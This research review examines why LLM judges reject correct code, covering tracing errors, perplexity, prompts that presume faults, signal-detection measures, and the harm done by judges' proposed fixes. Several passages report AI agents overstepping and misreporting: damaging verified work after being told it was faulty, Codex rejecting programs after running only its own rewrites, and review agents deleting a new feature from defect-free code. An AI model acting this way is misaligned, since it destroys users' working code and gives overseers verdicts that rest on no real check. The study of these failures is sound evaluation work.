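Studies of COBOL, which many businesses still use in old systems, mostly report that judges miss faults. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, tested four judges that IBM used in production. They gave the judges 100 COBOL programs with deliberate faults, such as writing to a file without checking that it was open. The judges found about 45% to 63% of the faults.

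These figures may overstate how well the judges detect faults. The researchers estimated the number of faults in a program by combining the judge's reports with a rule-based checker's findings, so a reported fault that didn't exist could count as a correct detection. They tested only faulty programs, so the false rejection rate is unknown. A judge that misses half the faults in incorrect COBOL programs might still reject many correct ones.

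*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes a judge that checks whether a Java translation behaves like the original COBOL program. People who reviewed the judge's scores and reasoning found that it sometimes reported errors that weren't there, and the developers revised its prompt.

### New and deliberately obscure languages

The available evidence on rarer languages is about writing code rather than judging it. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) found that models solved close to 100% of tasks in some common languages and more than half in most less common ones. In Gleam and MoonBit, which both have very little public code, they mostly solved fewer than 20%, mainly because they couldn't write valid syntax. A judge with the same weakness might mistake valid code for a syntax error, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 did with the SystemVerilog construct.

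*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models in five obscure languages whose inventors made them difficult on purpose. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single character. Another, Whitespace, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 tasks in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the five languages, even with the documentation in the prompt.

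The models' mistakes varied with the language. GPT-5.4 often wrote valid Brainfuck code that did the wrong thing, while nearly all its Whitespace programs failed before they could run. If the same gaps affect judging, a model might misread what a Brainfuck program does but fail to read a Whitespace program at all. However, reading a program is a different task from writing one, and these results don't show whether a judge that misunderstands code would reject or accept it.

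Models were better at writing code in unfamiliar languages when they had tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models run their code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per task. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the tasks in four of the five languages. In Brainfuck, it usually wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this method, its score fell from 79 tasks out of 80 to 29.

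A judge that can run a program needs to know less about its language than one that only reads the code, because it can compare the program's outputs with the requirement.

Much of the material for a direct comparison already exists. Sharma and colleagues' agents produced hundreds of programs in obscure languages that passed hidden tests, for tasks that models can also solve in Python. A researcher could show judges these programs and Python solutions to the same tasks, along with incorrect programs in each language. Each program was checked with only six hidden tests, though, so the labels would need further checks. *MdEval* (2024) offers correct and buggy programs with tests in 20 languages, but the mix of error types varies by language. Translating one set of programs into every language would avoid that problem if the translations introduced no new faults.

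## Why do judges find faults in code that works?

Judges that reject correct programs mostly claim that the programs behave wrongly, and seldom object to style or speed. Why they do so is less certain. The better-supported explanations are that judges make mistakes in working out what code does, and that some prompts encourage them to look for faults. Another possible cause is that language models tend to reject code they find improbable, but random variable names, which look very improbable, made most judges more likely to accept a program.

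### The reasons judges give

Jin and Chen took 4,190 explanations that their judges gave for rejecting programs labelled correct and sorted each into one category by its main complaint. In nearly half, the judge claimed that the algorithm was wrong or missed a step, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In others, the judge invented a requirement, misread a real one, or alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as `<` where the program needed `<=`. Another 12.8% fall into eight smaller categories, including far-fetched edge cases, imagined crashes, rounding errors, and complaints about speed or readability.

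Crupi and colleagues read 15 randomly chosen false rejections from each of their eight judges. The most common cause was hallucination, where the judge criticised statements that were not in the function or reported that something was missing when it was there. The second most common was misunderstanding the function's actual statements. Less often, a judge objected to a call to a function it couldn't see.

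Mahmud found that judges misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements about timing or coding conventions, and objected to legal SystemVerilog constructs. The published counts cover 86 false rejections by five of the twelve judges.

The categories in the three studies match only roughly. A dash means that the study gave no share for that kind of objection.

| The judge's mistake | Jin and Chen | Crupi and colleagues | Mahmud |
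|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the logic is wrong or incomplete | 48.2% | – | – |
| Describes code that isn't there, or overlooks code that is | – | 33% | – |
| Misreads what the code does | 13.2% (boundaries only) | 19% | 44% |
| Adds a requirement | 14.1% | – | 35% |
| Misreads a requirement | 11.7% | – | – |
| Objects to a legal or harmless construct | – | – | 17% |

A judge's false claim that a loop stops too early could belong in any of the first three rows, so the columns differ partly because of how the researchers defined their categories. They also differ because of which judges made the errors. GPT-4.1 mini produced 61 of Mahmud's 86 false rejections. Three of Crupi and colleagues' eight judges were small models whose verdicts the researchers considered too poor to interpret, and these models supplied as many cases as the better judges did. Stronger judges may hallucinate less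 than the 33% suggests.

### Some of the objections were right

A judge's complaint can look unfounded because the program was wrongly labeled correct. Farrag investigated the 135 programs labeled correct that at least one judge had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt, and found that 77 were defective. Another 29 had ambiguous requirements, and only 23 had no defect that Farrag could find. The other six kept the status from an earlier check.

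Most of the objections by Jin and Chen's less accurate judges must still have been wrong. But Farrag reused Jin and Chen's Python programs, so some of the 4,190 explanations probably describe real faults, and many are about MBPP programs that appear more than once.

Some of the judges' objections about edge cases are correct. Farrag ran some of the rejected Python programs alongside the repairs that the judges had proposed. In 64 cases the two gave different answers for an input that the requirement allows. The repair met the requirement in 57 of these cases and the original program did in two. The inputs included very large integers, negative or fractional numbers, text with unusual characters, and lists with repeated values. Someone sorting explanations without running the code could easily have dismissed objections about such inputs as far-fetched.

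Mahmud's counts also include a few justified rejections. All five judges rejected the one reference module that contradicts its specification, and those five rejections are among the 38 in the row for misread code.

### Which objections should unusual code provoke?

None of the three studies recorded how conventional each program was, so the answer has to come from the objections themselves.

An unexpected algorithm should mainly lead judges to claim that logic is wrong or missing. For example, a judge that expects a simulation of the Josephus problem might say this about code that uses the formula. Judges may also make hallucinated statements because they describe the usual solution from memory instead of the program in the prompt. Crupi and colleagues' figures don't show how often that happened.

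Misreading is the greater danger with terse and obfuscated code. The obfuscated power-of-two function contains the expression `items ^ ~-items`. A judge might treat `~` and `-` as cancelling out, since both look like negation. For an input of 8, it would then compute 8 ^ 8, which is 0, and predict that the function returns `False`. But `~-8` is 7, and the function correctly returns `True`.

Judges are prone to object to legal constructs when code uses an uncommon language or a little-used feature of a common one. These objections were the smallest of Mahmud's three main groups, with 15 of 86 cases, but all the modules came from established benchmarks. A collection chosen for its odd but legal constructs would give a judge many more chances to make this mistake.

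When a judge adds a requirement, the effect on unusual code could depend on what the requirement is. If the judge requires the power-of-two function to raise an error for fractional input, it will reject both the loop and the bit test. If it requires a customary form, as some of Mahmud's judges did with reset styles, it will penalize only code that departs from that form.

The judges rarely complained about readability, but this is weak evidence that they tolerate unreadable code. Jin and Chen's programs were reference solutions to short exercises, which give little reason for such complaints.

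### Do the stated reasons explain the verdicts?

Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first, so a judge may decide on other grounds and then write a reason to fit. Jin and Chen found 61 answers in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of these it rejected the program while describing it as correct. GPT-4.1 mini did the same with one of Mahmud's correct modules, answering "buggy" and then writing, "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect. The code is correct."

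Explanations can also be wrong when the verdict is right. When Jin and Chen's judges correctly rejected a buggy program, at least 91% of their explanations matched the recorded symptom, such as incorrect output, but only 38% to 75%, depending on the judge and benchmark, matched the recorded type of bug. Farrag's newer judges did much better on a different measure, with 99.5% of their explanations pointing to the line that the bug had changed. When a judge rejects a correct program, however, there is no fault to find, so its explanation cannot be accurate and may reveal little about what led to the rejection.

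Finding the cause therefore requires changing something about the code or the prompt and observing whether the verdict changes.

### Is improbable code suspicious?

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. A token with probability p carries −log<sub>2</sub> p bits of surprise, so a token with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit and a token with a probability of 1/8 carries three. Averaging over the N tokens of a text gives its cross-entropy:

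H = −(1/N) × Σ log<sub>2</sub> P(token | context)

Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H is the average surprise per token in bits. If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprises are 1, 1, 2 and 3 bits. H is then 1.75 bits and the perplexity is about 3.4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens each time.

Programmers often repeat themselves, which makes most code predictable. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, asked whether the unpredictable parts are more likely to contain bugs. They collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects and treated the lines each fix removed as buggy. They measured the unpredictability (cross-entropy) of every line with a simple model that counts how often short sequences of tokens occur, both in the project and in the same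 file.

Buggy lines were less predictable than other lines by an average of 0.80 to 0.84 bits per token, a small-to-moderate difference compared with the normal variation between lines. For fixes that removed no more than two lines, the difference was 1.67 to 1.80 bits. In one case, a programmer called `setSuccess` where the rest of the file used `trySuccess`. Correcting the call reduced the line's cross-entropy from 5.96 bits to 1.34.

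But the rule often fails. In another case, a programmer copied a line and forgot to change a variable name, so the buggy line looked familiar and the corrected one was more surprising. A correct line that wrote to a log also looked suspicious because nothing like it had appeared in the project. The data contained about 660 unchanged lines for every buggy one, so even if surprising lines were twice as likely as average to be buggy, more than 99% of them would be fine. When Ray and colleagues used surprise alone to decide which lines to inspect first, the result over the first 5% of lines was only 17% better than a random order. When they also considered the type of line and its history of bugs, the result was more than twice as good as random.

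A judge that has learned this pattern has good reason to check improbable code more closely, but improbability alone is usually not enough reason to reject it.

### Do judges prefer probable text?

Model judges favour predictable prose to some extent. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that they gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, whether or not the judge had written it. This could explain why some models favour their own answers, since a model's own writing is predictable to it.

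Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar pattern among related models. Judges from four model families chose between answers to 194 general prompts. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges. Answers from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. Adjusting for how probable the judge found each answer reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. The researchers describe this as an association because they didn't vary an answer's probability on its own.

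Perplexity leaves much of the variation in judges' preferences unexplained. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge chose between answers in different languages. Its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still favoured English over Chinese after controlling for the difference in perplexity.

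These studies measured preferences between pieces of text, and Ray and colleagues measured where bugs occur. None of the four tested whether judges reject correct programs more often when the programs are less predictable. Crupi and colleagues came closer by suggesting that human-written code seems less natural to a judge, but they did not test this.

If familiarity strongly influenced verdicts on code, judges should be most lenient towards their own programs. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, seven of the eight judges showed no such preference, and GPT-4-turbo showed a negligible one. In the Verilog study by Alvanaki and colleagues, only one of the four judges accepted its own correct designs more often than the other models' designs. Neither comparison rules out a small effect, because the models did not all solve the same tasks.

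### What random names reveal

Ray and colleagues found that lines with many new identifiers were far more surprising than average. If judges distrust code that looks improbable, replacing every variable name with random letters should therefore lead to more rejections. But in the study by Moon and colleagues, most judges accepted more correct programs after this change.

This refutes the simplest version of the unfamiliarity account, but perplexity could still matter, because random names don't necessarily raise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model splits a random name into 12 tokens and the program uses the name five times. The first use might carry 10 bits of surprise per token, or 120 bits. After that the model can copy the name, so the other four uses might add only 12 bits in total. The average over the 60 tokens is 2.2 bits. If the original name was a single token with 3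 bits of surprise at each use, the random name has lowered the average, even though it looks much stranger. A longer name would contain more of these easily copied tokens, which would fit the finding that longer random names made one judge more lenient. Testing this would require measuring the perplexity of the renamed programs.

The misleading comments are harder to explain with any version of the account. They were in ordinary English and left the code unchanged, but they raised false rejection more than anything else in that study.

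Judges may still distrust an improbable algorithm or an improbable combination of operators, which renaming doesn't test.

### Losing track of what the code does

A judge that cannot run a program can still trace it by choosing an input and following each variable. In Farrag's study, Claude Haiku did this well with a faulty function that was supposed to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced gcd(35, 21) to gcd(14, 21) and noticed that the next call would repeat those arguments, so the function would never finish.

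Mistakes in such a trace lead judges to the wrong verdict more often on correct programs than on buggy ones. Almost any mistake in tracing a correct program produces a wrong answer, which looks like a bug. A mistake in tracing a buggy program seldom produces the right answer, so the judge still rejects the program. Faulty tracing would therefore cause many false rejections and few false acceptances, as in the studies of short functions and Verilog modules. It would also cause more false rejections when a program takes more steps to follow. If a judge has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, a trace of 10 steps goes wrong about 10% of the time and a trace of 50 steps about 39%.

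This account fits the renaming result better than unfamiliarity does, because new names add no steps. Adding a function that the program never calls also adds no steps, and it had no consistent effect on verdicts. Flattening a program's control flow does add steps, and it made models worse at predicting outputs, though those experiments didn't measure its effect on verdicts.

Judging unusual code may require more tracing than judging conventional code. A judge can recognise the halving loop as a standard solution and accept it without tracing any values. A judge that doesn't recognise the bit test has to trace it or work out why it is correct.

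Mahmud's results suggest that some judges reject correct code they could follow, because they guess at a verdict before tracing it. Gemma 4 31B rejected 38.6% of the correct modules when it gave its verdict first and a short reason afterwards, and 34.2% when it was asked to trace the module after the verdict. The rate fell to 27.2% when it was asked for a short reason before the verdict, and to 15.8% when it was asked for a full trace before the verdict. Its false acceptance rate never exceeded 3.5%, so the judge had become more accurate and not just more lenient.

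Other errors persist when the judge reviews the same code again. Mahmud had GPT-5.4 judge each of the 228 modules five times with some randomness. It was wrong all five times on 28 modules and gave mixed verdicts on only 16. Random errors would produce more mixed verdicts. A fixed misconception, such as the mistaken width rule that led Gemini 3.8 Flash to reject a correct multiplier, would produce the same error every time.

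If tracing is the problem, giving the judge a program's real outputs should reduce false rejection. Farrag added the results of running the examples printed in each requirement, and false rejection under the explain-and-fix prompt fell by only 1.5 percentage points. With the adjudicated labels, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The test was limited because it covered only the printed examples, and many of the judges' objections concerned other inputs, which they still had to trace themselves.

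### Prompts that expect a fault

The explain-and-fix prompt asks for an explanation only when the judge finds a fault. The judge gives its verdict first, so the explanation and repair cannot influence it unless the model has already worked through them in hidden reasoning. But the request itself may suggest that the code needs repair, which would explain why asking for a fix increased false rejection.

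Language models tend to go along with the premise of a request. Farrag mentions this as a possible reason they edit correct code when told to find and fix a defect. Farrag also cites a 2026 study by Mao and colleagues, in which AI agents were told that work verified as correct was faulty, and then damaged it.

Judges may also look for faults when the prompt doesn't encourage them to. Jin and Chen note that boundary mistakes are common in real code, and suggest that models treat this general risk as proof of a mistake in the program they are reading. Unusual code may give a judge that is looking for faults more candidates, such as an unexplained constant, a missing loop or an operator in an unexpected place. If so, a prompt that encourages fault-finding would increase false rejection more for unusual code than for conventional code. Testing this would require giving the same judge both kinds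 of code, with and without such a prompt.

A judge can hold to a suspected fault without testing for it, even when it can run the code. Codex, the coding agent in Farrag's study, could run Python and used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of these, it first replaced the program with its own repaired version and ran only that. It ran the program as submitted only once. All 171 reviews ended in rejection.

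## Does accepting more unusual code mean missing more bugs?

Accepting more unusual code means missing more bugs if the judge merely becomes more lenient, because it then accepts more wrong programs along with the correct ones. A judge can avoid this by getting better at telling correct programs from wrong ones. In the experiments on style, the changes mostly altered how strict the judges were. Nobody appears to have measured both kinds of error for unexpected algorithms, so it is unknown how many more bugs judges would miss if they accepted more of these algorithms.

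### Strictness and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which researchers have long used to study how people notice faults, separates a change in a judge's threshold from a change in its discrimination. Suppose a judge scores how correct each program seems and accepts every program that scores above a threshold. Correct programs score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of wrong programs. Raising the threshold causes more false rejections and fewer false acceptances. Discrimination is the distance between the average scores of correct and wrong programs. When that distance grows, both kinds of error can fall.

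The measure d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores vary within a group. Two acceptance rates are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(share of correct programs accepted) − z(share of wrong programs accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge that accepts 84% of correct programs and 16% of wrong ones therefore has a d′ of about 2, while a judge that guesses has a d′ of 0.

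GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs of Moon and colleagues show how this works. On the unaltered programs, d′ is 1.024 − (−0.335), or 1.36. With comments that misdescribe the program, it is 0.266 − (−0.935), or 1.20. The same calculation for the other versions gives:

| Version of the program | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | Shift in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.7% | 36.9% | 1.36 | – |
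| Comments that misdescribe it | 60.5% | 17.5% | 1.20 | 0.68 stricter |
| Comment: a novice wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 1.38 | 0.21 stricter |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 1.21 | 0.19 stricter |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 1.28 | 0.16 more lenient |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 1.44 | 0.35 more lenient |

The misleading comments mostly made GPT-4o stricter. With 200 programs in each group, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.14, so chance could explain the drop of 0.16 in d′ but not the shift of 0.68 in the threshold.

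The random names had a clearer effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its threshold moved 0.31 towards acceptance and its d′ fell from 1.23 to 1.11, so it accepted more unusual code but also missed more bugs.

Youden's J can mislead here because it also changes with strictness. For GPT-4o, it falls from 0.48 to 0.43 with the misleading comments, which made the judge stricter, and by the same amount with the "correct code" comment, which made it more lenient.

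In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a purer change in strictness, though outside programming. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's criteria or broke one. The researchers varied how detailed a claim of self-checking each recommendation included. The models caught 99.3% of the bad recommendations with no such claim and 100% with the most detailed one. But the share of good recommendations rejected by the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%. The two strongest models barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a claim it cannot confirm as wrong. A judge that did this with code would reject an unusual algorithm whenever it couldn't work out why the algorithm was right.

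Older work on code found a trade-off between false alarms and missed bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, but it doesn't settle which balance is best. Models can also start out too lenient. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models judged whether programs had certain properties, and they missed 1,069 violations while raising only 148 false alarms.

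### When both errors fall

Some changes to a judge do improve discrimination. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, tested models on backtests, programs that try out a trading strategy on past prices. They wrote 48 clean programs and gave each one a twin with a single flaw, such as using prices from the future. DeepSeek V4 Flash audited all 96 under three prompts:

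| Prompt | Flawed programs caught | Clean programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General request for an audit | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| With a list of possible flaws | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| With a warning that clean programs are common | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

With the general request, the model flagged clean programs more often than flawed ones. The list of flaws reduced both false alarms and missed flaws, so it must have made the model better at telling clean programs from flawed ones. The warning may only have made the model less strict. If the scores of clean and flawed programs no longer overlapped much, a lower threshold could remove the false alarms without missing any flaws.

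How many bugs a lenient judge misses depends on how well it can tell correct code from buggy code. GPT-4o had a d′ (a measure of this ability) of only 1.36 on Moon and colleagues' programs, so any large change in how often it rejected correct programs came with a large change in how often it accepted buggy ones. Current judges are much better at telling correct short functions from buggy ones.

A single setting can also affect both strictness and discrimination. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, works like a threshold. In three models answering factual questions, temperature changed discrimination as well as strictness.

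### Can unusual style be evidence of a bug?

The best argument for being suspicious of unusual code is that it may be wrong more often than conventional code, in which case a judge that ignores style ignores useful information.

Some older evidence supports the premise. Ray and colleagues found that buggy lines were less predictable than other lines. *CodeBERT-nt* (2022) builds on that link but notes that unusual code may also be "simply a rare specific implementation instance".

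Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, compared two groups of model-written programs that passed the original HumanEval tests. One group also passed the stronger tests in HumanEval+, and the other failed them. For every model tested, the programs that failed the stronger tests had poorer style on all four measures.

However, "style" here meant following the prompt's instructions to use a certain naming convention, keep lines and functions short, or comment every line. One GPT-4o program broke the naming rule by using the variable name `str_num` when the prompt had asked for names like `strNum`. A model that misses such an instruction may well miss part of the task too. Harder tasks may also cause both kinds of mistake. None of this shows that a correct-looking program with an unexpected algorithm is more likely to be wrong.

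Suppose, though, that the premise is true and, to use invented numbers, 10% of conventional programs and 30% of unusual ones are wrong. The judge flags a possible fault in 90% of wrong programs and 10% of correct ones, so a flag is nine times as likely when the program is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a flag therefore multiplies the odds that the program is wrong by nine. For a conventional program, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%. For an unusual one, they rise from 3:7 to 27:7, or 79%.

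The same suspicion should therefore count for more when the code is unusual, provided the judge reads both kinds of code equally well. But if it also suspects a fault in 45% of correct unusual programs, a suspicion is only twice as likely when the program is wrong as when it is correct, and it raises the odds that the program is wrong from 3:7 to 6:7.

| | Chance of being wrong before reading | After a suspicion | After finding no fault |
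|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Unusual program, read equally well | 30% | 79% | 4.5% |
| Unusual program, read less well | 30% | 46% | 7.2% |

In the last row, a suspected bug is slightly less likely to be real in unusual code than in conventional code, even though unusual programs are wrong three times as often. A judge that accounts for the higher error rate should also account for being more likely to misread unusual code.

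### Why the verdict should rest on behaviour

The reply to the statistical argument is that an error rate describes a population of programs, while the judge has one program in front of it and must decide whether that program meets the requirement. Style is informative only while the judge is unsure what the program does. An input that produces a wrong answer shows that the program is wrong, however conventional it looks. If the judge can show that the bit test works for every integer, the failure rate of other unusual programs no longer matters.

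If a judge relies on style, its accuracy also depends on where it is used. Zhao and colleagues added irrelevant cues to judges' prompts, such as hints about who backed an answer. Accuracy rose sharply when the cue pointed to the right answer and collapsed when it pointed to the wrong one. A judge that penalises unusual code could do well on a benchmark where such code is mostly wrong, but badly on a project whose programmers use bit tricks expertly. Such a judge would also be easier to fool, because anyone can tidy a buggy program without fixing the bugs.

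A programmer can answer a claim about a particular input by running the program, but has no way to answer the claim that programs of this sort often fail.

Style can still be useful evidence despite these objections. If a judge has done all it can and is still unsure but must give a verdict, it will make fewer mistakes by using a real difference in error rates between conventional and unusual code. But that difference has to exist among the programs being judged, and a study of older models' naming habits cannot establish that.

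### A test with four groups of programs

Separating bias from sound suspicion takes correct and wrong programs of both kinds. The two power-of-two functions can supply an example of each with a small change to the condition that excludes 0 and negative numbers:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | `if n < 1: return False` | `if n < 2: return False` |
| Bit test | `n > 0 and n & (n-1) == 0` | `n > 1 and n & (n-1) == 0` |

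Both wrong versions return `False` for 1 and the right answer for every other integer, so their bugs are equally serious. A study would need many such tasks.

Suppose that a judge makes 7% of each error on conventional programs. Its results on unconventional programs could look like either of the last two rows (again with invented numbers):

| | Correct rejected | Wrong accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
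| Conventional programs | 7% | 7% | 3.0 |
| Unconventional, if the judge is only stricter | 31% | 0.6% | 3.0 |
| Unconventional, if it only discriminates less well | 23% | 23% | 1.5 |

A study that used only correct programs couldn't tell these two cases apart.

Some extra strictness toward unconventional code is justified if a higher share of it is wrong. In this model, if each type of error is equally harmful for both kinds of code, the threshold should rise by the natural logarithm of the odds ratio divided by d′. If 30% of unconventional programs and 10% of conventional ones are wrong, the odds ratio is (3/7) ÷ (1/9), or 3.86, and its logarithm is 1.35. A judge with a d′ of 3 should therefore raise its threshold by 0.45 standard deviations, which would increase false rejection from 7% to about 15% and reduce false acceptance to about 3%. The stricter judge in the table raised its threshold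 by a full standard deviation, so less than half of its increase is justified and the rest is bias.

Moon and colleagues' data include all four groups, but only for surface changes such as random names. Crupi and colleagues did not test buggy rewrites, so GPT-4 could have rejected many correct rewrites because it was stricter with rewrites, because it was worse at telling correct rewrites from buggy ones, or by chance.

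### Tests that reward rejecting everything

A judge that rejects every program gets a perfect score on a test with only buggy programs. Adding correct programs fixes this only if some of them are unusual. If a researcher plants bugs in 100 odd-looking programs and uses 100 plain reference solutions as the correct ones, a judge can still get a perfect score by rejecting the odd-looking programs and accepting the plain ones, without checking whether any of them work.

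When Ulesov and colleagues used the prompt with the warning, three of their four models caught every flawed program, but the false alarm rates of those three on clean programs were 0%, 17% and 79%. Without the clean programs as a control, the three models would have looked equally good. Some of the false alarms were objections to signs of careful work. In one case, a model wrote that a program assumed unrealistic trading costs and cited the line that set realistic ones. Models are likely to object in the same way to unusual code written for a good reason.

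Giving DeepSeek a suspicious role made it flag more clean programs without catching more flaws. It flagged five of the 48 clean programs as a "skeptical reviewer" and six as a "risk manager", but none as an "auditor". The auditor caught every flaw, while the risk manager missed two.

### Are artificial bugs too easy?

Researchers often make buggy programs by changing an operator or a value in a correct one. Mahmud tested whether such bugs are a fair test with 42 Verilog designs, each of which had a real bug from a language model's failed attempt and an artificial one. Twelve judges reviewed every version, giving 504 verdicts per type of bug. They missed the real bug in 28 verdicts (5.6%) and the artificial one in 9 (1.8%). The correct module was the same in both cases, and the judges rejected it about equally often, at 22% and 21%.

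Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug is part of code written to look right. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models for code review, points to a similar contrast. Its artificial bugs were familiar, unambiguous and confined to a few lines. When only real code changes were counted, the models' F1 score, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of alarms that are correct, dropped from 0.847 to 0.066. F1 also depends on how many samples contain bugs, so harder bugs may not explain the whole drop.

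Artificial bugs are not always easier than natural ones. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts could not reliably tell carefully planted bugs from natural ones. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that models repaired artificial security flaws less often than real ones. Repairing a flaw is a different task from noticing it, but the result shows that artificial bugs vary widely in difficulty.

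Unusual code can also have faults that come from the method itself. The power-of-two test that uses `math.log2` fails because of rounding, a fault that changing a symbol in the bit test would not produce. If a study plants only simple bugs in its unusual programs, a judge can catch them all and still miss the faults that make unusual algorithms risky. The study would then underestimate how many bugs a more lenient judge misses.

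### What each error costs

The right degree of strictness depends on the bug rate and on the cost of each error. GPT-4o's verdicts with and without the misleading comments can stand in for a strict and a lenient version of one judge. The lenient version accepts 24.2 percentage points more of the correct programs and 19.4 points more of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 programs, that means:

| Bug rate | Extra correct programs accepted | Extra wrong programs accepted | Correct ones gained per bug missed |
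|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.8 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 30% | 16.9 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 12.1 | 9.7 | 1.2 |

At a bug rate of 10%, the lenient version is better unless a missed bug is more than 11 times as harmful as a false rejection. At 50%, the strict version is better once a missed bug is 1.3 times as harmful. If unusual code really is wrong more often, that is another reason for a team to judge it more strictly, though the team should go by its own bug rate.

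Some missed bugs do far more harm than others. Stroebl and colleagues studied systems that keep generating programs until one passes a set of tests. They valued a correct program at 1 and gave a wrong one a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, it was best to stop after at most five attempts for all four models they examined, because later attempts were increasingly likely to pass the tests with a hidden fault. They note that the penalty could be much higher for security-sensitive code.

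False rejections do little harm in a system that can generate another program, unless the checker rejects every correct solution to a task. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happens in practice, but a judge with a systematic bias could cause it. For example, if only one known algorithm is fast enough for a task and the judge always rejects that algorithm, more attempts will not help.

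When people handle the rejections, the share of rejections that are false also matters. With Farrag's adjudicated rates for the explain-and-fix prompt, that share drops from about a third to 12% as the bug rate rises from 10% to 30%. With the audited labels, it drops from 59% to 27% over the same range.

### When a "fix" breaks working code

A false rejection does more damage when someone applies the judge's proposed fix. Farrag ran 406 fixes that judges had proposed for programs labelled correct. Of these, 335 passed the tests, 50 failed and 21 did not run, so 17.5% broke the program. Some of the original programs later proved defective. Excluding fixes to those programs, 35 of 121 fixes (28.9%) broke a working program, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 44%.

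The judges' fixes for programs that really were buggy passed the tests 93.1% of the time. Suppose a team applied every fix without testing it. Farrag's adjudicated rates imply these results for every 100 programs:

| Bug rate | Buggy programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 27.7 | 1.2 |

The fixes do more harm than good when fewer than about 2% of the programs are buggy. For unusual code, that threshold could be much higher. If a judge rejected 40% of correct unusual programs and its fixes broke the same share of them as in Farrag's study, the bug rate would have to exceed 11% before the fixes were worthwhile. Even a fix that passes the tests might replace a fast algorithm with a slower, more familiar one.

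In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which the balance shifted. Codex GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A model then reviewed each solution without running it and returned it either unchanged or improved.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Repaired | Broken | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
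| Codex | Codex | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |

Codex improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse. Much of the difference is explained by the bug rate, since 28% of Codex's drafts were wrong and only 9% of Claude's were. If Codex had repaired the same share of wrong drafts and broken the same share of correct ones as it did with its own, it would have repaired about six of Claude's drafts and broken about eight. It actually repaired a smaller share and broke a larger one, 12% of Claude's correct drafts compared with 7% of its own. Codex may have found another model's code harder to follow, which would be relevant to unconventional code. But Claude had also solved problems that Codex had not, so its correct drafts were probably harder to review, and with so few cases the difference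 could be chance.

Agents that edit code directly often change it when nothing is wrong. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked three Claude models to review proposed changes to open-source projects and fix any problems. Five of the changes had no planted defect, and each model reviewed each of them five times. Depending on the model, the agents edited the code in 64% to 100% of these runs. Unnecessary edits are not always harmful, but the largest model removed the new feature in 5 of its 25 runs, which clearly is harmful. When an external checker, sold by Wynter's company, reported no problems, the agents left the code alone.

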